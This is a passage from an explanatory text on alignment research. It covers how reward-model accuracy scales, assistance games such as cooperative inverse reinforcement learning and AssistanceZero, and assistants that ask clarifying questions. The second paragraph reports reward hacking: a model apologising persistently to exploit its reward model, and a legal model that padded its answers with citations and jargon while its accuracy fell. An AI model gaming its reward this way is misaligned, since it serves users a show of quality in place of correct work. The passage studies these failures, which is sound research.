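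They tested the effect of $M$ using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gain, compared with 57.1 per cent for $M$ itself. Because $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. If the square root is right, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40 per cent. The labels again came from a model, so hidden context did not affect them.

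In some recent training runs, language models have exploited flaws in their reward models. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies, and the language model apologised persistently until training collapsed. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between training steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. By the end of training, its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. Rubrics have the same weakness, which *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures by counting the criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger panel of judges rejects.

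An inaccurate reward model doesn't always produce a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a model which overrates every answer by the same amount still picks the best one. The damage depends on whether the model's errors favour the answers that optimisation selects.

### Assistance games

A learner that maximises a reward model treats the scores as its goal, including their errors. In an *assistance game*, the machine's goal is the person's utility, which it doesn't know. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person $H$ and a machine $R$ act in the same environment and both try to maximise

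$$J = E\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{\,t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t;\, \theta)\Big]$$

Only the person knows $\theta$, which describes what they want. The machine starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and updates these probabilities based on the person's actions. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) notes that learning from comparisons is the special case in which the person's actions only provide information about $\theta$.

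The earlier example shows why the machine might ask first. Suppose it is serving one person drawn at random from the judges. If it acts at once, its best choice is B, worth 4 on average. If it asks which answer the person prefers, it can give A to someone in the majority and B to someone in the minority, which averages $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4.6$. Asking is worthwhile if it reduces utility by less than 0.6. But this calculation requires the information that B might be worth 10 to somebody, which the machine could not have learned from pooled comparisons.

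Until recently, researchers had solved these games only for about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces one in Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and the assistant tries to help. Standard reinforcement learning produced assistants that built almost nothing, because they lost a point for each misplaced block and their early guesses were usually wrong. The paper's method trains a network to predict the finished house and the person's next action, then searches ahead using those predictions.

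A simulated Minecraft builder needed 245 actions working alone, 241 with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and 179 with the new assistant. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, the new assistant removed the others like them. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare it with a full RLHF assistant because judging single moves would be difficult.

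*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Its assistant lists what the user might mean and weights each possibility. It then simulates the answers to a question and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. The tests used language models in place of human users. In planning household tasks, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, it often acted without asking. Ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications the longer they reasoned.

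*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for repeated games that approach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the reward of the best fixed joint strategy. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

Assistance games also need a model of how people act on what they want. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains, what an action reveals depends on the person's whole strategy, because the machine has to consider what they would have done if they had wanted something else. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human builders. The two that assumed people simply try to maximise their reward were worst at predicting real players' actions. The best predictor was a model trained to imitate five people, using recordings of 18 building sessions,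 but it built more slowly than they did. The researchers trained their final assistant with a model that combined imitation and planning, which predicted people slightly less well but built at about their speed.
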